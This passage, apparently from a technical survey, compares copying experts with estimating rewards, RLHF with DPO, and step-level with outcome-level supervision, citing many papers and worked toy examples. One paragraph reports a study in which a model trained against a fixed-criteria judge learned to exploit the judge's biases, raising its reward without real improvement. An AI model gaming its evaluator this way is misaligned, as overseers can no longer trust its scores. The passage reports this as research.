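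One learner copied the expert. The other two estimated a reward, one using SCIRL and the other using Relative Entropy, which also received 50 short runs of random behaviour. The researchers turned the estimated rewards into policies with an exact planning algorithm that was given all the probabilities in the problem. The copying learner was not given these probabilities, so the other two had an advantage.

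The results depended on the kind of reward the expert was maximising. In the first experiment, every pair of state and action had its own random reward, and copying did better than both methods that estimated rewards as the expert's run got longer. In the second, at most one pair in fifty had a nonzero reward. The methods that estimated rewards improved, while copying got somewhat worse, especially with little data. In the third, the reward depended only on the state. Copying got worse again, and both other methods did better than it.

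Piot and colleagues explain this by how far ahead the expert has to look. If every pair of state and action has its own reward, the best action depends mostly on the immediate reward. A wrong action loses little reward, because the next state will offer similar ones. The learner would also need a lot of data to estimate a separate reward for each pair. If the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only through where it leads, and one wrong action can take the learner away from what the expert was aiming for. The learner also has less to estimate, because there is only one reward for each state.

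In a second set of experiments, they changed the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. They made 50 altered versions of each problem, in which an action could still lead to the same states as before, but with different probabilities. They compared the learners with a perfect copy of the original expert, which is the most that copying can achieve.

| Expert's reward | Original dynamics | Altered dynamics |
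|---|---|---|
| Random for every state and action | Copying did better as data increased | Copying still did better |
| Zero for nearly all pairs | Copying got slightly worse, estimating rewards improved | With enough data, estimating rewards beat even a perfect copy |
| Dependent on the state alone | Estimating rewards did better | Estimating rewards beat even a perfect copy, with less data |

With random rewards for every pair, the original expert's policy remained nearly optimal after the change, so there was little to gain from planning again. With the other two kinds of reward, the old policy lost much of its value, and a program with a reasonable estimate of the reward could find a better one. This supports Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer, but only for some kinds of reward. Piot and colleagues had no theory to explain the pattern. Their problems were small enough to write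 out as tables, and all the altered versions allowed the same moves.

### Copying over long runs

The factor (1 − γ)² in the 2013 bound reflects an old worry about copying, that a small mistake early in a run can take the program into states the expert never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes more mistakes. For runs with a fixed horizon H, the standard analysis assumed a chance of error at each of the H steps and let each error add loss over the remaining steps, so the total loss grew with H².

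Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a common form of copying avoids this. They suppose that the program sees n runs and chooses from a set of |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The total reward in a run lies between 0 and R. The older bound on the loss was proportional to RH log(|Π|/δ)/n, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the program trains with the *logarithmic loss*, the new bound is

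8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The logarithmic loss is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the program gave to the expert's action. Engineers already use it widely, including to train language models. The bound no longer includes H directly. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, so the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. If the program does what the expert would do throughout a run, it loses nothing. If it departs from the expert at least once, it loses at most R, however badly it behaves afterwards. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of a departure. Until the first departure, the program and the expert go through the same states, so this probability is the same whether we measure it on the program's runs or on the expert's. The program can therefore learn from the expert's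 runs alone. When it is trained with the logarithmic loss, the probability of a departure shrinks as the number of runs increases, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the runs.

The walker who distinguishes a hundred kinds of sky has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies. With 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 584R/n, so after 5,840 runs the program loses at most a tenth of the largest possible total, whether a run lasts a week or a year. That is a lot of runs, and the guarantee covers the worst case, but the bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

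The improvement depends on using one rule throughout the run, as when a single neural network picks every action. If the program has to learn a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H, and the loss can again grow with H². An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy. The loss then falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, and the number of runs needed can grow with H². Foster and colleagues tested copying on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards scaled for run length, the loss was no greater in longer runs, and in BeamRider it was slightly smaller.

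Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that asks the expert what to do in the states the program itself reaches can improve on their guarantee for deterministic experts when each step can earn up to 1. Asking the expert in this way had seemed to be the only way to avoid the quadratic growth. They accept that it may still help in practice, for instance if none of the program's candidate policies matches the expert's. They also cite work in which methods that estimate rewards cope better with long runs, provided they know the dynamics or can practise in the environment. So some of the advantage of those methods comes from extra information about the environment, much as in the 2013 experiments.

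This strengthens the case for copying when the program will operate in the same environment as the expert, but the guarantee doesn't cover other environments.

### Taking a reward to a new environment

Suppose the café closes and its road now leads straight to the office. Under the original rewards, the main road earns 5 and the café road earns 1, so the walker should change routes. A program that copied the walker's old habit will still take the café road. A program that estimated the shaped rewards and stored them by state and action will also take it, because it has recorded 8 for the café road and 3 for the main road. Fu, Luo and Levine described this entanglement with the old environment.

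The program could avoid this mistake by storing a reward for each move from one state to another and applying the shaping formula again. The café road would then earn 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and the main road 3, which ranks them correctly. But the café road never led straight to the office in the demonstrations, so the program can't learn that move's reward from them. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If rewards may depend on the next state, we can choose any expected reward for each action whose effects have changed, and some reward function will match those choices while fitting everything the expert did before.

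*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) starts from the same difficulty. Even if a learner knows the expert's policy exactly, a set of rewards remains equally plausible, and these can lead to different policies in a new environment.

Demonstrations in a second environment can settle the matter. Suppose we watch the noisy walker both before and after the café closes. Before, the walker takes the café road on about 80 per cent of mornings, which shows that

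(café road) + 0.9 × (café to office) − (main road) = 1.4.

Afterwards, the walker takes it on about 2 per cent of mornings, which shows that

(café road) − (main road) = −4.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.9 × (café to office) = 5.4, so the walk from the café to the office is worth 6. This rules out the shaped value of −4. The only remaining unknown is whether to add the same number to both roads from home, and that can't affect the choice between them.

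*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in ways that cause failures in another. Some environments are also more informative than others. In one of the paper's examples, a reward learned in the first of two environments works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first.

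The two environments also have to be different enough. If the café closed on only one morning in a hundred, and the walker never knew which, the café road's share would drop from 80.2 to 79.3 per cent. The two equations would still have a unique solution in theory, but a small error in either percentage would change it a lot. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats how well two environments identify the reward as a matter of degree. It measures the difference between their dynamics as an angle, and proves that the larger the angle, the better the recovered reward works in a new environment.

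When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it therefore matters where we collect them. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose the dynamics. It cycles through the available versions until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests a demonstration in whichever version should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. A version is informative if the expert's behaviour there would change noticeably with the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the walker's case, a program that had only seen demonstrations with the café open would learn most from one with the café closed.

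Villin and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the worst loss across the available versions falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of versions. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested to learn an equally transferable reward, and its rewards also worked best under unseen dynamics. The method is a much more developed form of an idea from Piot and colleagues, who suggested in 2013 building an algorithm that learns from several altered versions of a problem.

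Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program knows how noisy the expert is. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. Choosing the dynamics well therefore removes the ambiguity due to shaping but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann described. More demonstrations won't help if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available versions reveals.

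A learner with access to only one environment must rely on assumptions about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for rewards with a simple mathematical structure, including ones that change over time. One of its simulated agents explores a grid until it gets thirsty, then heads for water. Rewards learned this way on one grid produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour on grids with different dynamics, and the comparison methods did worse there. Such a method works as long as real rewards have that structure.

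Estimated rewards can also fail in places the expert never went, even if the dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that must move to the centre of a square after seeing four demonstrations. Widely used methods give high rewards only close to the demonstrated paths, so a program that starts elsewhere gets no guidance. Szot and colleagues instead train a policy on the current estimate of the reward, check how well that policy predicts the expert's actions, and adjust the reward to improve the match. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations too. On two robot-control tasks, programs trained on these rewards succeeded more than twice as often in difficult new settings as programs trained on rewards from the older methods. They also generalised more than twice as well as programs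 that copied the expert directly, even though the reward was adjusted only to make a policy copy the expert better.

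## Training language models through a reward model or directly

Engineers who train language models also have to choose between learning a policy and learning a reward. They often work from comparisons instead of demonstrations, because people who couldn't write a good summary of a long article can often tell which of two summaries is better. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to adjust the model's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer.

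The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers first train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They usually assume that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and engineers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. They then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, which is the model as it was before this training. The penalty keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

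In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a shorter method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula that turns any policy into a reward.

### The reward hidden in a policy

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference policy. For each prompt, RLHF maximises the average, over the policy's own answers, of

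r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, give each answer the weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and let Z(x) be the sum of these weights over all answers. Dividing each weight by Z(x) gives a set of probabilities, π*. If we rewrite the objective in terms of π*, it becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π/π*). That average is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

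r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. Suppose a walker asks a chatbot whether to take an umbrella, the chatbot can give only three answers, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability | Log of best/reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe." | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| "Yes, it may rain." | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
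| "Yes, it will rain after three." | 2.08 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2 and 8, so the weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to 2, so halving them gives the best probabilities. Each number in the last column is the reward minus 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. This matters because computing Z(x) would mean adding up a weight for every answer the model could write. DPO replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref) and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly.

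Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, the formula can express every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to such an amount. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another, just as Mr Smith's bets couldn't show whether he wanted his wife to live. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that the reward recovered from a DPO policy is an optimal advantage, and that potential shaping can change it without changing the policy.

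People judge the model's answer, which is its act, so this reward isn't a utility over effects in the world. "Yes, it may rain" has a reward of 0.69 whether the walker who follows the advice stays dry or carries an umbrella all day without needing it. If the walker moves to a drier town, the advice gets worse but its recorded reward stays the same. Both routes therefore produce an act-level description, one by scoring answers and the other by choosing them.

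Within a single answer, however, the distinction between actions and outcomes still applies. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the complete answer is a trajectory. A reward model scores the trajectory, while a policy chooses each token.

### When both routes reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a reward model and training directly produce the same policy under idealised conditions. The first version of the theorem leaves out the reference policy. It assumes that the available reward models match the available policies, so that each reward model scores answers exactly as some policy's log probabilities do. It also assumes that every stage of training reaches the exact optimum.

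Under these assumptions, the reward model that best fits the comparisons corresponds to a policy that is the best one for that reward. This policy also makes the recorded choices most likely, so DPO would find it too. The result holds for any amount of data, however few kinds of answer the comparisons cover. A second version of the result includes the reference policy and also requires that the available policies include the one each method would choose from all possible policies.

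The theorem makes it unclear what is gained by using a reward model. Engineers often build one from the same network as the policy, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Fitting it to the comparisons can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. When the reward model later scores the policy's new answers, those scores include no new human judgements.

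Swamy and colleagues tested this on a standard summarisation task with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same starting point on the same comparisons. They used DPO for both routes so that a difference in algorithms couldn't explain the result. For the route through a reward model, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. All other settings were the same. They repeated the training with three random seeds and had the language model GPT-4o judge the summaries.

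Training through a reward model did about 10 to 12 percentage points better than training directly, with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human judgements. To check that the improvement didn't come from quirks of GPT-4o, the researchers computed the training objective itself, and training through a reward model did better on that measure too.

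### Looking for the cause

Some researchers attribute the gap to the fresh summaries, since a policy might learn more from its own current answers than from old ones. Swamy and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain how fresh summaries would help, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. Another suggestion is that DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy when the comparisons cover too few kinds of answer. Swamy and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but both routes in their experiment used the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a more direct penalty didn't close the gap in earlier work.

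The extra pairs might instead make it easier to search for a good policy, as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. The researchers tested this by adding prompts from another dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs, but the results barely improved. They also considered whether reward models make better use of varied data. When they trained everything on a narrow set of comparisons, with summaries only from the starting policy, the reward model could still improve the DPO policy.

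Reward models might also generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with one whose score was the sum of the policy's log probabilities for each token. The ordinary model was more accurate on new comparisons, even when they came from the same source as the training data. Adding the reference policy, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. These results don't explain why two models with the same data and nearly the same network differ.

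They keep the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model needs fewer comparisons to learn what makes a summary good than a policy needs to learn how to write one. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches through all policies. Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most succinct description of a task rests on a similar idea.

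The chatbot's three answers show why the policy is more complicated than the reward model. Two of them begin with "Yes". The reference policy starts with that word 40 per cent of the time, and the best policy does so 70 per cent of the time. The right probability for "Yes" depends on the rewards of both answers and on how often the reference policy gives each one. If the reference probabilities of the two answers were 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy would begin with "Yes" 81 per cent of the time, even with the same rewards. The reward model scores only complete answers, so it does not need to combine rewards and probabilities in this way.

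Converting a policy into a reward only requires taking a logarithm, which is much easier than solving the planning problem needed to convert a reward into a policy. The difficulty remains in DPO's formula, because the score for each token must already include the value of everything that might follow it. The stored rewards that combined the walker's tastes with the weather forecast had the same property.

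Swamy and colleagues reasoned that, if this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where writing is no harder than checking. They tried summaries of only two words, which require almost no planning, and training through a reward model gained at most about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To score summaries accurately by this measure, a reward model would have to encode the human summary, which could then simply be written out. The reward model brought no improvement here, but a second round of ordinary DPO brought a little, so the policy could still improve.

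These tests are the best evidence for the explanation, because they could have shown it to be wrong. Other results support it less strongly. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The explanation also implies that the gap would vanish with unlimited comparisons, but the gap stayed about the same as the researchers varied the amount of data. They conclude that the task would need far more comparisons than they had, which may be right but is hard to check.

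### Implicit and explicit reward models

We can use the reward implied by a DPO policy to rank answers, as we would a separate reward model. Researchers call the DPO policy used this way an *implicit* reward model and the separate model an *explicit* one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each ranked the preferred answer first.

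On test data similar to the training data, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of the tests. When the test data came from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 per cent. Across five settings with shifted prompts, shifted answers or both, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most. These modest losses affected later training. The researchers trained a policy that won 10.1 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 after DPO for two more rounds on its own answers. Its win rate rose to 13.9 per cent when the explicit model ranked the answers and to 11.1 per cent when the implicit model did.

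*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each kind of model computes its score. An explicit model turns the whole answer into a list of numbers and calculates the reward from that list. Answers with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so training that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the others. An implicit model's reward depends on the probability of the answer's particular tokens, relative to the reference. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it may make "Certainly" less likely, because the probabilities of all possible first words add up to one. An answer that starts with "Certainly" can then lose reward even if it means the same as one that starts with "Yes".

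They tested this with prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Both kinds of model learned to prefer four answers expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2 per cent right, far worse than guessing. Training had taught the implicit models to prefer certain phrases, and the preference reversed when the phrases changed.

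In a more realistic test, the researchers trained six language models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. The figures are average accuracies.

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 75% | 65% |
| Reworded, or translated into French or Spanish | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and computer code | 62% | 72% |

The last row goes against the general pattern, since the implicit models did better by 10 points on new subjects. The proposed cause doesn't explain that result, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work. Their models also differed clearly on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no difference. An engineer therefore can't assume that the explicit model will be more accurate on every kind of new answer.

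Razin and colleagues also dispute the explanation that implicit models judge badly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a fixed factor. If that factor is 8 and the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may write one only eight times in a billion.

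They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A solution is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model 98.0 per cent. But the language model behind the implicit model never produced a correct trip.

This weakens Swamy and colleagues' claim that the gap between writing and checking answers also explains why implicit models are less accurate. It doesn't refute their account of why the final policies differ, and Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may matter there. A policy whose implicit reward ranks answers accurately is still of little use as a chatbot if it can't write good ones.

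### When a model can't express the right answer

The equivalence theorem assumes that the available policies include the ones we're looking for. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability separately. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a small example to show how DPO can then go wrong, even with unlimited, accurate data.

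A policy chooses among three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Its one adjustable number, θ, sets their probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start, θ = 0, so the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO with β = 10 moves θ to about 0.1, because the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and the policy's implied difference in reward between the two is βθ. This correctly makes the first answer more likely than the third, but it also cuts the probability of the second answer, the best of the three, from 33 to 30 per cent, and the average reward falls to 1.97.

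With an accurate reward model, RLHF would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02. DPO would do the same if most of the comparisons were between the first two answers. DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared, because a policy that can't fit all the comparisons fits the most common ones.

The paper's remedy keeps the direct route but adds a temporary correction for each answer in the training data, so the policy alone doesn't have to fit every comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with these corrections scored 39 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, compared with 27 per cent when trained with ordinary DPO. The paper compares the method only with other direct methods, but the improvement suggests that some of DPO's weakness comes from its particular algorithm and could be fixed without adding a reward model.

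The reward model may also be the one that falls short. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in each case with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can express the best policy** | Both routes find it | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
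| **Policy model can't** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either may win |

If neither the reward model nor the policy model can express what it should, but the two have matching limits, training through a reward model and training directly work equally well. A version of DPO that collects new human comparisons of the policy's current answers can then do better than both. If only the policy model is too weak, new comparisons may not help, even when an elaborate method chooses which answers to compare.

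Shi and colleagues reproduced these cases with GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, by freezing parts of the network so that training couldn't change them. RLHF performed better when they restricted the policy and gave it a perfect reward model. A version of DPO performed better when they restricted only the reward model, and also when they restricted both, probably because their reward model was then the weaker of the two. They think weak policies are the more common problem in practice, because a policy has to learn the value of every partial answer, while a reward model of the same size only has to score complete ones.

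### How many comparisons each route needs

Even if both models can express the right answer, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which d features describe the first token but only k of them affect its reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n once n is large. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k log(d) is about 69, so, ignoring constants, DPO needs at least 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

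The advantage comes from knowing that few features matter. This helps in training a reward model, but the policy's score for the first token includes the value of the possible second tokens, which may depend on every feature. Reaching the ideal rate also requires limiting how many features the reward model may use, which is slow to compute. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, proportional to √(k log(d)/n). With the same figures, and again ignoring constants, this is better than d/n only up to about 14,500 comparisons. Razin and colleagues object that the result needs an unusual kind of reward model and a method tailored to the task.

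Shi and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training is therefore a useful separate check. They trained models by both routes on between 1,000 and 9,000 judgments of which of two answers was better or safer. Explicit reward models ranked answers more accurately than implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

### Comparisons between the finished policies

The first experiments favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO, then the standard algorithm for RLHF. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither policy was trained on.

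Shi and colleagues' explanation for DPO's early success, a weak reward model, is incomplete, because in one of the experiments, on writing positive film reviews, DPO did better even than PPO with the true reward. PPO may have failed to find the best policy for the reward it had. The equivalence theorem assumes that training finds this policy, but reinforcement learning on language models is often unstable.

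Tests published in 2026 still differ on which route works better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained models from two families on the same set of comparisons and measured how often each beat its original version, leaving out ties. Some runs started from the original model and others from a version already trained to imitate example answers.

| Model | Starting point | DPO | Optimising a reward |
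|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen | After imitation | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | Original | 47% | 68% |
| Gemma | After imitation | 54% | 76% |

Optimising a reward did better in three of the four cases, but the best score for Qwen in this table came from DPO. The starting point mattered as much as the method, because starting with imitation raised DPO's score for Qwen by 35 points and barely changed the other. The two methods were never compared directly with each other, so a higher score doesn't prove people would prefer that method's answers.

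The 2026 evidence on judging answers more clearly favours explicit reward models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that explicit models rank newly generated answers more accurately than implicit ones. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked 55 per cent of pairs correctly, while several explicit models scored between 62 and 70 per cent. That comparison is less controlled because the models were trained differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends an explicit reward model when comparisons are scarce, and DPO when the policy model can express people's preferences well.

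*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured the gap between writing stories and checking them by generating several stories and selecting the best. With two to choose from, the selected story beat a single attempt more than half the time, and the win rate rose with the number of stories. But when the researchers trained a model against a judge with a fixed list of criteria, the reward rose almost to its maximum without consistent improvement in the stories, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's biases. The researchers therefore had the model compare its own stories with one another, since earlier work suggested that comparisons are harder to exploit.

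## Labelling every step or only the result

When someone picks the better of two stories, a single judgement covers hundreds of words, and a program that learns from it has to work out which words made the difference. Scores raise the same problem. If a friend rates the walker's week at 4.4 out of 5, we can't tell from the score which of the walker's five decisions about the umbrella were good. Engineers call this the *credit assignment problem*. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives a manufacturing example in which a semiconductor wafer fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps and nobody knows which step caused the defect.

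Trainers can avoid the problem by labelling every step of a run (*process supervision*) instead of only the completed run (*outcome supervision*). When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a step is usually a line or paragraph of working, and the result is the final answer. Step labels became popular after *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) reported that they could work better than result labels on hard mathematics problems. But they are expensive, because someone has to read and judge all the working. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much a learner loses without them.

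### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues assume that the label on a run is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Each total is then an equation in which the step rewards are the unknowns. Suppose the walker takes the umbrella on three cloudy mornings and leaves it on two clear ones, and the week is worth 4.4. The next week has two cloudy mornings and three clear ones, the walker follows the same rule, and the week is worth 4.6. If *a* is the reward for taking the umbrella under cloud and *d* the reward for leaving it under a clear sky, then

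3*a* + 2*d* = 4.4

2*a* + 3*d* = 4.6.

The solution is *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 1. We could work out the other two rewards from weeks in which the walker behaves differently. In larger problems, Jia and colleagues use regression to find the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. They estimate the rewards from half of the runs, use the estimates to label each step in the other half, and pass those labelled runs to any algorithm that learns from step labels.

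The estimated rewards are useful only if they give the right value to policies other than the one that produced the data. Suppose that all totals lie between 0 and 1, that the learner sees n runs, and that it chooses among |R| candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the value of any policy is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

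C measures *coverage*. For each state-action pair at each step, we divide how often the new policy reaches the pair by how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the data come from a walker who tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to take the umbrella, and the new policy always takes it, C is 2. If the new policy uses a pair that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The number of runs the learner needs to reduce the error to ε is proportional to H³C/ε², so doubling the horizon H requires eight times as many runs if coverage stays the same.

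### Why the loss is only polynomial

Many theorists had expected a much worse result, because each label belongs to a whole run and so the data seemed to need to cover whole runs. The coin-tossing walker takes the umbrella on all five days in only one week out of 32, so the ratio for whole runs is 32. That ratio rises to 1,024 over 10 days and to more than a million over 20, while the ratio for single mornings stays at 2.

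Covering single steps might not be enough if errors in the estimated rewards could cancel, making the totals right in the data but wrong under a new policy. Suppose the estimate for *a* is 0.2 too high and the estimate for *d* is 0.2 too low. In a week with three cloudy mornings and two clear ones, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by only 0.2. But some weeks have five cloudy mornings, which puts the total off by 1, and the regression would detect that.

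The general proof relies on the Markov property, which means that, given the current state, what happens next doesn't depend on how the agent got there. For any state that appears often in the data, the errors that build up before it therefore vary independently of the errors after it. Independent variations couldn't cancel every time, so if the totals are nearly right, both sums of errors must be nearly constant for that state. A constant error before the state can cancel an opposite one after it, but then it also cancels under any new policy that passes through the state. Such errors are a form of potential shaping, like the altered rewards on the café route, and do no harm.

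States where the errors vary a lot must therefore be rare in the data. The new policy visits them at most C times as often as the data does. The chance of reaching one during a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Because the proof only adds these chances over H steps, its bound grows as a power of H instead of exponentially.

The basic method needs data that cover every policy the second stage might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a cautious version, which assumes the worst about whatever the data don't determine and only needs the data to cover the best policy.

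The result from Jia and colleagues helps less with language models than it may seem. When a model writes one token at a time, the state is usually the whole text so far, so two runs that have diverged never share a state again. Covering single steps then means covering whole runs. They acknowledge this when they apply their bound to DPO, and expect larger improvements in fields such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

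### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many runs are needed when only results are labelled and the goal is a sum of rewards. They let each step earn between 0 and 1, so a run can earn up to H, and they allow noisy labels that are right on average. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after about H⁴C/ε² runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the fourth power, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of runs needed by 16. On the same scale, Jia and colleagues' bound would require H⁵. An earlier lower bound for step labels is H³/ε², and Ren and Xie conclude that replacing H step labels with one result label increases the number of runs needed by a factor of H.

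Their lower bound comes from a chain of H steps with two actions at each step and no chance events along the way. A rough argument shows where the fourth power of H comes from. Suppose the better action at each step earns Δ more than the other, and the noise in the label is as large as H, the range of the total. Detecting a difference of Δ then takes about (H/Δ)² runs. A learner that can't tell the actions apart loses an amount proportional to HΔ over the run, so to keep the loss below ε it has to detect differences of about ε/H. Substituting ε/H for Δ gives H⁴/ε².

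Some of this growth comes from holding the allowed error, ε, fixed while the total gets larger. If we instead allow an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible total, doubling the horizon quadruples the amount of data needed.

### When the result is not a sum

Ren and Xie also study goals where a run counts only if every step succeeds, much as one false line can invalidate a whole proof. Picture a lock with H switches that opens only when all of them are in the right position. The data come from people who set the switches at random, so each switch is right half the time and C is only 2. But a random attempt opens the lock only once in 2^H tries on average, and a failed attempt rules out just one combination. The number of runs needed therefore doubles with each extra switch. To get within 1/8 of the best success rate, any learner needs at least 2^(H−2) runs, which is 256 for 10 switches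 and 262,144 for 20.

The difficulty comes from the labels, because the lock would be easy to learn if they were more informative. If the label gave the number of correct switches, a dozen random attempts would usually be enough to work out a ten-switch code. If every switch had its own label, one attempt would be enough.

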